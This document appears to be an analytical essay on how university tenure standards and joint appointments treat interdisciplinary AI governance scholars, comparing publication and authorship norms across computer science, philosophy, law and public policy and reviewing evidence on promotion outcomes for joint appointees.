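Departments have a good reason to hold candidates to disciplinary standards, because somebody has to notice when the work is wrong. A computer scientist who misunderstands product liability can publish the mistake in a machine learning venue without any reviewer objecting, though a specialist in the subject would quickly see it. A historian on Lamont and colleagues' grant panel admired a proposal about Russia, and it took a specialist to point out that eleven books on the topic already existed. The National Academies criticize barriers to interdisciplinary work but acknowledge that these often grew out of customs that arose "generally for sound reasons", in a system that trains scientists in great depth.

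Without that check, AI safety researchers outside universities can repeat earlier work and earlier mistakes. According to Transformer, specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, ignore academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. A paper cited in the same article warns that research on "scheming", the possibility that AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes some fifty years ago and read too much into what the animals did. A psychologist who knows that history may be better placed to spot the problem than an enthusiastic AI researcher.

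Borrowing from another discipline doesn't guarantee this protection, and Mussgnug (2026) argues in *Interdisciplinary research* that in AI ethics it can even make matters worse. The argument starts from a common error in applied AI, which is to confuse what one cares about with the data that stand in for it. For example, a program meant to identify the patients who most need care may actually predict how much their care costs. Costs depend partly on insurance, so a badly insured patient can appear healthier than they are. Social scientists have long dealt with this problem and have developed methods, known as measurement validation, for checking whether a measure captures the intended concept. In 2021 Jacobs and Wallach proposed that AI researchers adopt these methods.

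Mussgnug agrees that this would be an improvement, but notes that developers of educational AI who tried it tended to adopt only the parts of validation they could turn into statistical tests. They often left out harder questions, such as what learning is and how it depends on the classroom and the individual student. A system could then pass the tests and still be used to keep students under surveillance or to take away decisions that belong to the teacher.

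Mussgnug's deeper objection is that borrowing presents applied AI as a separate field. Education researchers already have rules about consent, privacy and student autonomy, many of which they learned from past mistakes. Treating educational AI as a separate field makes these rules optional for its developers, and adopting a few of them makes the field look respectable. Developers would have to follow the rules from the start if people regarded their work as education research with a new tool. Mussgnug compares AI to the computer, noting that an economist who uses one to simulate a market is still doing economics.

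A sceptical department chair could argue that if AI in schools is education research, an education department should hire the people who study it and judge them by its own standards, and that law schools should do the same for people who study AI liability. The chair could also cite *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, a citation study which found that borrowing between disciplines is often thin.

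Mussgnug criticizes one kind of interdisciplinary research, in which AI developers pick up useful parts of another field and leave the rest. One of the three responses Mussgnug considers is to look for better kinds, including research in which each field has to question its own assumptions. The argument also concerns who should answer to which standards, and it doesn't imply that the members of one department can judge a colleague's work in two fields.

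A single department is badly placed to catch the failure that Mussgnug describes. Education researchers are the people most likely to notice that a study of educational AI borrowed only the easy half of validation, but they don't sit on a computer science tenure committee. The computer scientists who do may well be impressed by the statistical tests. The ethnographies that lasted a few days also came out of computer science laboratories, where researchers had a strong incentive to spend their time on results that other computer scientists would recognize. Disciplinary evaluation thus produces some shallow interdisciplinary work, because researchers get credit for the half that their colleagues can read and little or nothing for doing the other half properly.

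Mussgnug's proposal also works best where AI enters a practice that already has its own standards, such as teaching or medicine. Much of AI governance doesn't fit that description. One example is the question of when an AI developer should have to tell the government about a dangerous capability. Lawyers have experience with disclosure duties, computer scientists know how unreliable the tests for such capabilities are, and political scientists know what agencies do with the reports they receive. Each could find a serious error in the others' work, but none has a complete set of standards for judging work on the question.

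A department that wants expert criticism of a candidate's work can bring in judges from every field the work relies on. But if a lawyer, a computer scientist and a political scientist each expect the best work in their own field, one person's six years of research will rarely satisfy all three. Written tenure standards could set how much each judge may demand, if they address the question at all.

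## Tenure standards in computer science, philosophy, law and public policy

The four main fields behind AI governance have conflicting written standards for tenure. At the same university, a scholar could have five publications that might satisfy the law school, only one of which would clearly count towards the six articles the philosophy department expects. Some universities have added wording that welcomes interdisciplinary research, and professional bodies recommend more such wording, but neither group offers much evidence that it changes tenure decisions.

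The University of Kansas is a useful case because its computer science, philosophy and law faculties all publish detailed standards, so the differences between their standards can't be due to the type of university. Standards from Arizona State University and American University show how much standards vary between departments in the same field. Written rules are incomplete evidence, though. When the Volcker Alliance, a nonprofit concerned with public service, was researching *Tenure and Promotion at Schools of Public Affairs*, its advisers urged it to ask about unwritten considerations as well.

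### What counts as a main publication

Computer scientists publish much of their best research at conferences, which many other fields use mainly to discuss unfinished work. The University of Kansas' *School of Engineering Promotion and Tenure, Electrical Engineering and Computer Science* (last updated March 2026) allows a conference paper to rank with an article in a top journal. The department considers a conference exceptionally good if it accepts at most 20 percent of submissions. It also trusts the reviewing of two societies, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Association for Computing Machinery. American University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023) for computer science likewise treat journals and refereed proceedings as primary forms of publication, on the grounds that the field moves too quickly for journals alone.

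Philosophy departments differ on whether they expect tenure candidates to publish articles or a book. Under the University of Kansas' *Promotion and Tenure Procedures, Department of Philosophy*, a candidate should typically have at least six substantial, refereed philosophical articles, about one a year. Arizona State University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines for Philosophy* (2024) set no fixed number of publications but advise candidates to aim for at least six, and add that a monograph is not the norm. American University's *Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion of Tenure-Line Faculty* (2023), which cover philosophy and religion, describe a refereed book as the usual format.

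Law schools expect fewer but much longer pieces. The University of Kansas' *School of Law Criteria and Procedures for Promotion and Tenure* typically require three major publications and one minor one, all of good quality. A major article usually runs at least 25 or 30 pages, often two or three times that, and may have hundreds of footnotes. Under American University's *Washington College of Law Guidelines for Promotion and Tenure*, faculty don't measure scholarship by the number of pages or pieces.

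Schools of public policy look for refereed articles but also give credit for influence outside the university. The *Promotion and Tenure Criteria and Guidelines for Tenure Track Faculty* (2025) of Arizona State University's School of Public Affairs favour highly selective refereed journals and academic presses but set no required number of publications. Evidence of impact can include research that practitioners apply or use in training. The *Promotion Guidelines for Tenure-Track Faculty* (2019) of the University of Virginia's Frank Batten School of Leadership and Public Policy include engagement with the practice of leadership or public policy among the grounds for tenure. If a regulator adopted an AI governance scholar's proposal, that could support the scholar's tenure case at these schools, but the Kansas philosophers' article count would not include it.

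### Student editors and shared credit

Students run most American law reviews and choose and edit the articles, usually without outside referees. Authors submit to many reviews at once. The University of Kansas law faculty warn that the top general journals receive thousands of submissions and prefer authors from top schools, so a prestigious placement partly reflects where the author works. The Kansas faculty therefore take responsibility for judging the articles themselves.

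Departments outside law can't easily evaluate law review articles. The computer science department at the University of Kansas assumes that the publications it evaluates are peer reviewed unless someone states otherwise. A law review article would be an exception, and the committee would have to read sixty pages of legal argument to judge its quality. The computer science department at American University accepts unrefereed journal articles as a separate kind of evidence and allows citations as a sign of their impact. A law review article would therefore have a place in the file, although its raw citation count may look low beside those of machine learning papers.

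Tenure committees in computer science and philosophy also evaluate authorship differently. The University of Kansas computer science department expects a candidate to publish mostly with students, as the lead or mentoring author. A philosopher at Arizona State University must state their share of a co-authored article and receives credit only for that share. If a professor and two doctoral students contributed equally to a paper, the computer science department would treat it as evidence that the professor trains students, while the philosophy department would credit the professor with a third of a publication. A single-author article earns full credit in philosophy but does not show a computer science committee that the candidate can run a research group.

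Law schools differ on co-authorship. The University of Kansas law faculty encourage it and accept that the authors' contributions may be impossible to separate. American University's law school expects scholarship to be "in some substantial part a personal statement" and asks the candidate for a memorandum on who did what, which it may show to the co-authors. The School of Public Affairs at Arizona State University weighs authorship by individual contribution and the norms of the discipline, which is sensible only when the authors' disciplines have similar norms.

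### One dossier in four departments

A hypothetical tenure candidate studies who should answer for harm caused by AI agents. The candidate has two papers at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where computer scientists publish alongside lawyers and social scientists. The candidate is the lead author of three on the first paper and did half the work. On the second, the candidate is fourth of five authors and did a fifth of the work. The other publications are a 55-page law review article and an article in a respected philosophy journal, both written alone, and an article in a selective, refereed policy journal, written in equal shares with a political scientist.

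The table shows how the four units would probably treat each publication, judging by their written standards.

| Publication | Computer science, University of Kansas | Philosophy, University of Kansas | Law, University of Kansas | Public affairs, Arizona State University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT paper as lead author | Main publication | Refereed, but probably not philosophy | Minor publication, perhaps more | Depends on the candidate's discipline |
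| FAccT paper as fourth author | Counts, but shows little leadership | Refereed, but probably not philosophy | Minor publication at most | Depends on the candidate's discipline |
| Law review article | Lacks peer review | Lacks peer review | Major publication | Acceptable as an exception |
| Philosophy article | Refereed, but in an unfamiliar journal | Main publication | Major if the faculty accept it as legal scholarship | Probably a main publication |
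| Policy article | Refereed, but in an unfamiliar journal | Probably not philosophy | Major if the faculty accept it as legal scholarship | Main publication |

The computer science department would easily recognize the two FAccT papers. If FAccT accepted 25 percent of submissions in those years, it would not meet the department's standard for an exceptional conference, but the ACM's name would still help. The department sets no minimum number of publications. At Saint Louis University, the computer science department considers tenure unlikely with fewer than three original papers, so two FAccT papers would be one too few. That department also counts work with researchers in other disciplines, so the article with the political scientist might be the third. The philosophy article is just as far from computer science, but the candidate wrote it alone, so a rule about collaboration doesn't obviously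 cover it.

In the Kansas philosophy department, the candidate has one article that clearly counts toward the expected six. The department gives some credit for all legitimate research, but it wants most of a candidate's publications to appear in places that philosophers respect, and only one of these five does. The committee might also count the policy article if it is mainly about moral responsibility.

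The philosophers at Arizona State University sound more welcoming. They describe many parts of philosophy as inherently interdisciplinary and mention the connection between philosophy of mind and AI. But even if they accepted all five pieces as philosophy, dividing credit by contribution would give the candidate 3.2 publications (0.5 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5). The candidate could still succeed, because quality is the central criterion there and the figure of six publications is only advice.

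The law school's decision depends most on how its members interpret their own rules. On a strict reading, the candidate has one major publication, where three are usual, and perhaps a minor one. On a generous reading, the law, philosophy and policy articles are all major and the first FAccT paper is minor, which meets the standard exactly. The rules permit the generous reading, because the faculty may treat a shorter work as major if it is significant enough, and they must not apply the numbers in a way that disadvantages scholars who write "interdisciplinary articles of shorter length".

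At the School of Public Affairs, the FAccT papers are the main risk. The school values conference presentations as a sign of recognition, separately from publications, so a committee member who doesn't know how computer scientists publish could mistake both papers for talks. The school accepts other outlets that suit a candidate's discipline, but this candidate's discipline may be unclear. The school also looks for coherence, which five papers on a single problem should show if the candidate explains how they connect.

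The tenure home's standard normally comes first, so a candidate doesn't have to meet the standards of all four fields. In computer science, the candidate would have been safer replacing the other articles with three more FAccT papers, while a philosopher would have been safer avoiding FAccT. Either change would make the record easier to approve, but the record would then leave out much of what the candidate knows about liability.

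A sympathetic department may still hesitate to support an unusual case. The University of Kansas philosophers report that a weak or poorly supported recommendation fails and also damages the credibility of their later ones, so they want evidence that non-philosophers can understand. Six articles in known journals are easy to explain to a college committee. A department that recommends someone with one philosophy article and four pieces from elsewhere could lose some of the committee's trust, even if its own members admire the work.

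### FAccT's non-archival option

FAccT has tried to reduce one of these conflicts by letting authors choose between archival and non-archival publication. An archival paper appears in full in the conference proceedings. A non-archival paper is presented at the conference, but only its abstract appears in the proceedings. According to the calls for papers, the non-archival option leaves authors free to submit the full paper to a journal in their own discipline, and reviewers hold both kinds of paper to the same standard.

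The choice matters because journals generally want unpublished work. A philosopher who publishes a full paper in the proceedings gets a publication that many philosophers don't recognize, and may no longer be able to publish the paper in a journal they do recognize. With the non-archival option, the philosopher gets comments from computer scientists and can still submit the paper to a journal.

Choosing FAccT's non-archival option can weaken a computer scientist's tenure case. American University's computer science department lists conference presentations with published abstracts as non-refereed publications. A non-archival FAccT paper has passed the same review as an archival one, but a committee that followed this list literally would group it with preprints.

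A later journal article would solve this problem if it were accepted before the tenure dossier was due. According to the University of Kansas computer scientists, it is not uncommon for journals to take 18 to 24 months from submission to acceptance. Suppose a candidate presents a non-archival paper in June 2025 and submits it to such a journal the same month. The journal would accept it between December 2026 and June 2027. If the dossier were due in September 2026, the candidate would have only the abstract and a manuscript under review.

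Co-authors from different fields may also need the same paper published in different places. A doctoral student in computer science needs the full paper in the proceedings before applying for jobs, while the philosopher on the team needs a journal article before a tenure review. The team can choose only one of these for each paper. Some teams could write two papers that differ enough to publish separately, but this would take more work and might produce a worse account of the problem.

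The option deals only with where a paper appears. A philosophy department can still decide that a study of how companies audit their models isn't philosophy, or a computer science department that an argument about moral responsibility isn't computer science.

### Proposals for broader criteria

Several organizations have tried to change the tenure criteria. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) recommends that tenure committees recognize the value of research on the ethical and societal effects of computing, whether it stays within one discipline or combines several. The report argues that such research will attract leading scholars only if it counts in performance reviews.

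The committee cited the acceptance of conference papers as a precedent. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories, published a memo explaining to tenure committees how computer scientists publish. The department at American University still relied on that memo in 2023. Under Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department sends the college's tenure committee an article from the same association along with a candidate's dossier.

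The precedent shows that a field can get its customs into written standards, but the earlier change was easier because computer scientists already agreed that conference papers mattered and only had to convince others. For research on the effects of computing, the people who need convincing include some of the computer scientists who cast the first votes. The request is also less definite, since it is harder to tell whether a committee sufficiently recognized the value of a study of AI liability than whether it counted a conference paper.

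*Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion for Interdisciplinary Faculty* (Klein, Moranski and Schindler, 2016), written on behalf of the Association for Interdisciplinary Studies, makes more detailed proposals. It recommends that universities revise criteria designed for single disciplines instead of expecting interdisciplinary professors to fit them. The revised criteria should drop wording that excludes interdisciplinary work and give examples of what counts. It also recommends that candidates use the dossier to describe their field, its publication venues and the people qualified to judge it.

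Klein and colleagues recommend the University of Southern California's tenure manual as a template. The manual urges committees to make a special effort to understand how other disciplines publish and share authorship. In the invented case, a computer science committee that followed this advice would find out how law professors judge law reviews before evaluating the 55-page article. It could still decide that the article didn't belong in a computer science record.

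The guidelines could even hurt the hypothetical candidate, because Klein and colleagues emphasize evidence that a scholar has integrated several disciplines, not just contributed to each separately. Departments can more easily judge papers that each stay within one discipline, but a committee looking for integration might see a law article, a philosophy article and a policy article as three separate contributions. The candidate would have to show that the argument in each depends on the others.

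American University's philosophy and religion department has adopted some of this language. Its members commit to recognizing and rewarding cross-disciplinary scholarship, including good work in non-traditional venues. They also accept that the usual measures of impact have limits for such work, and allow several kinds of evidence instead. A candidate may focus on one field or span several, but must show "significant achievements in advancing knowledge" in the chosen field or fields.

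A strict reader of the "and/or" could require the invented candidate to advance philosophy, law and computer science, while a lenient one could accept an advance in any of them. The United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework took the lenient view for articles, accepting originality and significance in one field, in several or in how an article combines fields. The American University department also kept the refereed book as its usual format, and the invented candidate doesn't have one.

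### Whether new wording changes decisions

*Interdisciplinary and collaborative work* (Klein and Falk-Krzesinski, 2017) reviewed the literature and existing policies and found that university-wide policies on interdisciplinary work were rare. Individual schools had done more, especially in medicine. In a 2005 survey that all 125 medical schools answered, 15 had revised their guidelines since 2002 to emphasize interdisciplinary team science and another 24 were considering it. In a separate survey of 58 institutions with federal awards for clinical and translational research, 32 of the 42 that replied had some language on interdisciplinary research or team science.

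Most of the policies that mentioned such work kept the traditional criteria, such as leadership and originality, with small adjustments. For example, a school might credit a middle author who could prove a "significant" role. Only a few had criteria specifically for contributions to a team, and Klein and Falk-Krzesinski describe even those as vague. Under most of these policies, a committee would therefore use much the same tests as before, but with an added reason to apply them leniently.

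These surveys count policies and don't show whether more interdisciplinary candidates received tenure. The National Academies committee acknowledged that there was little if any data on whether its recommendations work. It based them mainly on its members' expertise, outside presentations and some promising early efforts, and it called on research sponsors to support evaluations.

A single department's records could hardly show whether revised criteria change tenure outcomes. If the department reviews one candidate a year, a rise in its tenure rate from 70 to 80 percent means one more success in a decade. Comparing many universities would provide more cases, but those that adopt new wording may already be friendlier to interdisciplinary research. A convincing study would follow assistant professors from hiring, before and after the change, at universities that revised their criteria and at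 similar ones that didn't.

### More discretion for committees

One objection to broader criteria is that they give committees more discretion, which a hostile committee can use against the candidates they are meant to help. The University of Kansas philosophers accept that they need to quantify their standards, partly because candidates "need and deserve to know" what counts. If the standard is six articles, an assistant professor with four in the fourth year can see that two more are needed. If the standard were a significant contribution to one or more fields, the same person would have to guess what older colleagues will find significant two years later.

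The danger is greater when the committee has an interest in the result. Fini and colleagues argued that Italian accreditation panels voted to protect their disciplines from successful outsiders. A panel with that motive would find it easier to reject someone under a vague standard than a definite one.

However, numerical publication requirements protect candidates less than they seem to. The Kansas philosophy department requires at least six articles for consideration but does not guarantee tenure to candidates who have them. The law school also says that meeting its numbers does not entitle a candidate to tenure, and both units judge the quality of each piece. A committee that wants to reject a candidate with enough publications can still call them weak, so the numbers mostly limit its freedom to approve someone who has too few.

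Broader criteria therefore help some candidates and put others at risk. In a philosophy department, giving the committee more discretion would do little harm to the hypothetical candidate, who has one clear philosophy article out of six. A colleague with seven good philosophy articles on AI could lose the protection of a clear numerical standard, which makes it awkward for the committee to deny tenure and gives a candidate something to cite in an appeal.

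Specific examples could reduce this trade-off. A philosophy department could state that a full, refereed FAccT paper counts as an article if its argument is philosophical. A computer science department could count a law review article if legal experts confirm its quality. Candidates would then know what to write, and the committee would still judge whether the work is good.

Lists of examples go out of date, though. FAccT first met in 2018, so a list of acceptable conferences written in 2017 would have left it out. A department could instead record such equivalents in a new professor's letter of appointment and review them each year. Klein and colleagues recommend that everyone involved agree on such a document at hiring and consult it throughout the tenure process.

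## Joint appointments and split tenure

A written agreement at hiring matters even more for a professor who answers to two departments. Universities often create joint posts for work that crosses fields. Computer science and public policy departments, for example, could jointly hire an AI governance scholar, and people from both fields would then have a say in the tenure decision. But a second department doesn't reliably protect the candidate. At the one university with detailed figures, jointly appointed assistant professors had about half their colleagues' odds of promotion.

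### How two units share a professor

In a courtesy appointment, a professor has a title in a second unit, which normally provides no salary or tenure. In a joint appointment with one tenure home, the professor usually has regular duties in both units, and both may pay part of the salary, but only one grants tenure. In split tenure, each unit holds a stated share of the tenure.

The University of Washington lets a full-time professor hold tenure in at most two units and permits only three splits: 100/0, 67/33 and 50/50. Tenure in a unit guarantees funding from that unit. A unit with a zero share can still pay part of the professor's salary and let the professor vote in its meetings, but it makes no lasting commitment.

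Suppose an AI governance scholar has 67 percent of their tenure in public policy and 33 percent in computer science. If the public policy appointment ended, the computer science appointment would end too, unless computer science offered a share of at least 50 percent. If the original split were 50/50, computer science would become the primary unit.

The American Psychological Association's *Appointment, Tenure, Promotion, and Merit Review Considerations for Psychologists* (2014) warns that a unit with a zero share of a professor's appointment, as in a courtesy appointment, may still expect the professor to teach, serve on committees and attend meetings. It recommends writing these expectations down.

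### When the two units disagree

Louisiana State University's *Joint Appointment Procedures* for its College of Humanities and Social Sciences cover cases where one unit wants to keep a professor and the other doesn't. The unit with the larger share of the appointment is the tenure home. The other unit votes first and sends its report to the tenure home, which then votes and forwards both reports to the dean. The dean makes a recommendation to the provost.

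A hypothetical candidate studies how public agencies use AI to decide benefit claims. The candidate's tenure home is political science, and philosophy holds the smaller share of the appointment. Half of the candidate's work is based on interviews with officials, and the other half is about when a citizen is owed an explanation for an automated decision.

If the political scientists strongly support the candidate, but the philosophers strongly object that the argument about explanations adds little to an old debate, a dean who recommends tenure may also move the whole post to political science. The candidate keeps the job but may lose the philosophy teaching and students that were part of the reason for taking it.

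The votes could also be reversed, with the philosophers admiring the argument and the political scientists thinking the interviews are too few to support any general claim. If the dean still recommends tenure, the post stays joint. If the provost and president agree, the candidate then has a permanent job mainly among colleagues who voted against them, and will need those colleagues' support again for promotion to full professor.

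The asymmetry probably has a practical reason, since moving the post to philosophy would require a department with a small share to take on all of it. It also gives a negative vote different consequences for each department. If the philosophers oppose the candidate and the dean disagrees, they may simply be released from the arrangement, whereas the political scientists would have to accept the result and so have more reason to persuade the dean.

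Both rules apply only when the dean recommends tenure and the units hold "strong" opposing views. The procedures don't define "strong". In a milder disagreement, the dean weighs the two reports as in any other case. Still, a negative vote in the tenure home doesn't automatically end the case, whereas at the University of South Carolina it does unless the candidate appeals.

The two votes are also not independent, because the political scientists read the philosophers' report before they vote. The report could sway doubtful colleagues for or against the candidate. Professors who belong to both departments normally vote only in the tenure home, so the person best able to judge both halves of the research may be missing from the philosophy vote. The dean must step in if this leaves philosophy with fewer than six voters.

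LSU also tries to bring out disagreements before the sixth year. The heads of both units and an associate dean meet with the candidate together every year and discuss what kinds of publications each unit expects. If the units reach different conclusions in the third-year review and the dean renews the appointment, the dean's letter becomes the authoritative statement of what the candidate must do for tenure. An AI scholar could learn from that letter which department's objections to take seriously while there is still time to respond.

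### Who runs the review

Many universities put one unit in charge of the review but differ in how much power they give the other unit. The table compares Columbia University's *Joint and Interdisciplinary Appointments*, the University of Illinois guidelines (2018) and the University of Michigan's *Joint Appointments*.

| | Who prepares the dossier | Who votes | Written terms at hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
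| Columbia University | Home unit, in consultation with the other | Both units, each through its own tenure process | Shares of salary and space, and contributions to each unit |
| University of Illinois | Home unit, in consultation with the other | Both units, with separate recommendations if they disagree | Duties and voting rights in each unit, and the home unit |
| University of Michigan | Depends on the primary unit's rules | Usually the primary unit, but each unit if both could grant tenure | Normally a primary unit; further terms vary |

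At Columbia, even a 50/50 appointment needs a single administrative home, but the candidate must go through both units' tenure processes. Illinois prefers the two units to take a joint position on the case and reports their votes separately. If the units belong to different colleges, each college also acts on the case. Computer science and law are usually in different colleges, so a scholar of AI liability with a post in both could need favourable recommendations from two units and two colleges before the file reached the provost.

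Michigan's approach is simpler for a candidate with one tenure home, because that unit's rules usually govern the whole review. It is riskier when tenure is split, because each unit normally decides on its own share and the university has no obligation to enlarge a part-time tenured appointment. If only one of two units with equal shares granted tenure, the professor could apparently end up with a permanent half-time job.

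Research centres usually have less formal power than departments. Columbia gives the example of a cancer centre that pays 80 percent of a professor's salary, but only academic departments at the university can nominate someone for tenure. An AI policy institute in the same position could pay most of a scholar's salary and still have no vote on their tenure.

The American Psychological Association recommends a joint process for preparing tenure cases, partly because candidates can get conflicting advice when each unit runs its own. It also recommends that both unit heads and the professor sign an agreement covering teaching, service, the balance between disciplinary and interdisciplinary publications, and how each unit judges journals. The agreement can also include "retreat" rights, which let the professor move to a single unit under stated conditions. At LSU, by contrast, the dean decides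 whether to allow such a move.

An agreement about which publications count is less useful if either unit can change it alone. Columbia normally requires everyone to consent to a change. Illinois suggests that units consider restructuring the appointment if their third-year reviews differ considerably.

### The shared positions at MIT

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing shares 25 faculty positions with departments across the university and had filled 20 of them by mid-2026. Each professor has a joint appointment in a department and one of the college's own units. For example, Brian Hedden's post combines philosophy with artificial intelligence and decision-making, and Bailey Flanigan's combines political science with computer science.

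The original plan in the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Organizational Structure* (2020) was meant to keep the two units from reaching competing tenure verdicts. When they hired an untenured professor, the units would name a primary unit, usually the home department, and describe the tenure process in a written agreement. The agreement could name senior scholars elsewhere who exemplified the area, to show a later committee what sort of career the university had in mind. The second unit would join the deliberations and its head would write a letter for the file, but only the primary unit would make a departmental recommendation.

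The plan also gave departments a financial reason to keep shared professors. If one left, a position that the college had provided would go back to the college, normally to be used only for another shared hire, perhaps with a different department. A philosophy department that denied tenure to a colleague who worked on AI couldn't count on hiring a conventional philosopher as a replacement. MIT now treats the plan as a historical record, and its current procedures may differ.

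MIT's *SCC/Philosophy Assistant Professor, Tenure-Track* (2021), an advertisement for one of these jobs, placed the tenure home in the Department of Linguistics and Philosophy. The new professor would also teach in the Schwarzman College of Computing. MIT sought expertise in philosophical issues related to computing, or in moral and political philosophy with an interest in the ethics of computing. Applicants could therefore tell which department would lead the review, but not how it would treat a paper written for computer scientists. The college's *Promotion and Tenure Process* requires an internal login, so outsiders can't check whether the college has special standards for jointly appointed professors.

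It is too early to judge the programme by its tenure decisions. The college began building the group in 2021, and someone who started the advertised philosophy job in July 2022 would reach the usual sixth-year review in 2027–28. None of the 15 people named in MIT's 2026 tenure announcements for engineering and for the humanities, arts and social sciences is among the 13 shared professors the college names, who include Hedden and Flanigan. The announcements cover only two of MIT's schools and list only successes, so this absence doesn't mean that MIT turned anyone down.

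Joint posts at MIT can lead to tenure. The MIT Media Lab announced tenure for Danielle Wood, who studies satellite technology and also has an appointment in aeronautics and astronautics. However, her post isn't one of the college's 25, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often joint appointees get tenure.

### Promotion and workload in joint posts

Researchers have paid little attention to how joint posts affect careers. *Joint appointments and the professoriate: Two houses but no home?* (2009) studied science educators with appointments in two departments and described the professional consequences of interdisciplinary work for professors as still unclear. Most later work is advice or personal experience, but one substantial dataset exists.

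*Matthew Effect in Market Competition* (Tian, 2020) examines personnel records from 1990 to 2016 at a large public research university. The analysis compares Black and white professors and counts only formal joint appointments, not courtesy ones. It includes 147 assistant professors with joint appointments and 1,788 without.

Assistant professors with joint appointments had about half the odds of promotion to a tenured post as those in a single department (a coefficient of −0.691 on the log-odds scale), after adjustment for race, gender, department and year. Halving the odds would reduce a 70 percent chance of promotion to about 54 percent, though this conversion is rough because Tian estimated the odds from yearly records.

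The usual explanation is that two departments create twice the meetings, committees and students. In *Promises and Potential Pitfalls of Joint-Appointments for Population Health Scholars, Part 1*, Bostean and Carpiano repeat a common saying that a post that is 50-50 on paper becomes 75-75 in reality. ChronicleVitae's *How Joint Appointments Stall the Careers of Ethnic Studies Professors* describes Jeannette Jones, who joined the University of Nebraska at Lincoln in 2004 with a post in ethnic studies and history, and whose workload grew after tenure, when both departments expected more service. Neither source measured working hours.

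Tian's data partly fit the workload explanation. Professors published less after a joint appointment began, relative to colleagues appointed in only one department. But the promotion gap was almost the same (−0.681) when Tian adjusted for publications, citations and how interdisciplinary the research was. If joint appointments hurt people only by reducing their output, that adjustment should have removed most of the gap. The two estimates use somewhat different samples because publication data were missing for many people, so we can't tell from them exactly how much of the gap comes from lower output.

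Tian suggests that evaluation is also a problem, because committees may not know whom to compare a jointly appointed professor with, and neither department has to take full responsibility for the decision. According to NYU Shanghai's *Inequality*, Tian also says that universities hold these professors to the same standards as their colleagues, even though joint appointees may spend more time on tasks that count for little in promotion.

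To test whether evaluation is harder in traditional departments, Tian scored each department from 0 to 1 by the variety of its professors' doctoral fields. Philosophy scored 0, political science 0.44, law 0.50, electrical engineering and computer science 0.65, and public policy 0.79. The estimates for joint appointments were −0.635 in the less varied half and −0.694 in the more varied half, and only the first was statistically significant. Tian concludes that joint appointments do more harm in the less varied departments. However, the estimated harm was slightly larger in the more varied half, and it missed significance because the estimate was less precise. The results are therefore no reason to think that a joint post is safer for an AI scholar in public policy than in philosophy.

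Other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. A department might accept a candidate it isn't enthusiastic about if another department pays half the salary. Tian found no significant difference in publications before hiring, but that check covered only 185 people. Professors who began in one department and added another at least a year later also had lower odds of promotion, about a third the odds of colleagues who stayed in one. This makes it less likely that weak enthusiasm at hiring explains the gap, although some of these professors may have added a second department because they were doing badly in the first.

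Joint appointments were also far more common among Black assistant professors (25 percent) than among white ones (6 percent). Tian found lower odds of promotion for jointly appointed professors within each group, so race alone doesn't explain the gap. Departments with no Black professors were more likely to appoint a Black assistant professor jointly, which suggests that universities created some of these posts to increase diversity rather than because the research needed two departments. The results may not apply fully to posts that a university designs around a field such as AI governance. In the published version of the study, *Stretched Thin* (2024), Tian and Edward Smith likewise report lower output and retention among jointly appointed assistant professors.

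Tian's analysis also includes a rare American estimate of how interdisciplinary research itself relates to promotion. With joint status, output and citations held equal, people whose publications were more interdisciplinary had lower odds of promotion. A rise of 0.1 on an index similar to Rao-Stirling lowered the odds by about 7 percent. A rise of 0.3, roughly the difference between the AI liability article and the mostly technical paper in the earlier examples, would reduce a 70 percent chance of promotion to about 65 percent.

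The estimate for interdisciplinary research depends heavily on how departures are counted. The main analysis excluded people who left more than two years before their review or moved to a higher-ranked university. When Tian counted every departure before tenure as a failed promotion, that estimate shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for joint appointments hardly changed. At this university, holding a joint appointment seems to have mattered more than doing interdisciplinary research.

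### A second supporter or a second judge

Whether a second department helps a candidate depends largely on what the dean does when the two departments disagree. Suppose each department would support a candidate 80 percent of the time and they judge independently. Both support the candidate in 64 percent of cases, they split in 32 percent, and both oppose in 4 percent. A joint candidate does as well as a candidate in a single department only if the dean backs the joint candidate in half of the splits (64 + 16 = 80).

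The calculation changes if the tenure home is the more sceptical department. Suppose computer science is the tenure home and would support an AI governance scholar 50 percent of the time, while public policy would do so 90 percent of the time. Both support the scholar in 45 percent of cases, and they disagree in 50 percent. Review by both departments is better for the scholar than review by computer science alone if the dean sides with the scholar in more than 10 percent of the disagreements. If public policy is the tenure home instead, adding computer science helps only if the dean sides with the scholar in more than 90 percent of them.

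A joint appointment helps most when the scholar's tenure home doubts the work and the other department can explain its value, and least when the tenure home is already sympathetic. But when the two departments disagree in the first case, the dean usually has to overrule the tenure home for the scholar to get tenure, which deans may be reluctant to do. If both departments must approve, as may be required for each half of a split tenure, the second department only adds another chance of rejection.

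These figures also depend on the assumption that the candidate's work would be equally good in either kind of post. If extra duties reduce output, as Tian's results suggest, both departments will see a weaker record. An agreement that limits total teaching and service would help, but the candidate would still have to get to know two sets of colleagues. Joint appointments also have practical benefits. IAPHS's *The Promises and Potential Pitfalls of Joint-Appointments for Population Health Scholars* mentions access to more sources of internal funding.

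At the University of Illinois, a professor with a post in only one unit can ask for other units to take part in mentoring and in the tenure review. For instance, a computer science department could add one or two law professors to its review committee, while the candidate taught and served only in computer science. The university tells departments not to hold it against the candidate if another unit declines to take part. The outside members may not have a vote, though, and the candidate would still depend on the computer scientists to listen to them.

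## External review letters and the choice of reviewers

When a single department reviews a candidate, it still gets opinions from other fields through external letters. For a scholar of AI governance, these may be the only expert opinions on the parts of the work that the department can't judge. But the language of the letters seems to depend more on the writer than on the candidate, and the usual rules for choosing writers exclude many of the people who understand interdisciplinary work. None of the studies below measured whether interdisciplinary candidates get worse letters.

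### Who writes and what departments ask

Departments usually choose referees from two lists, one from the candidate and one of their own. According to Cervato and colleagues, universities require between three and 20 letters, and six is a common target. The names on the department's list tend to come from the personal and professional networks of the chair and committee members. A computer science chair who knows few lawyers will struggle to name a good referee for an article on AI liability.

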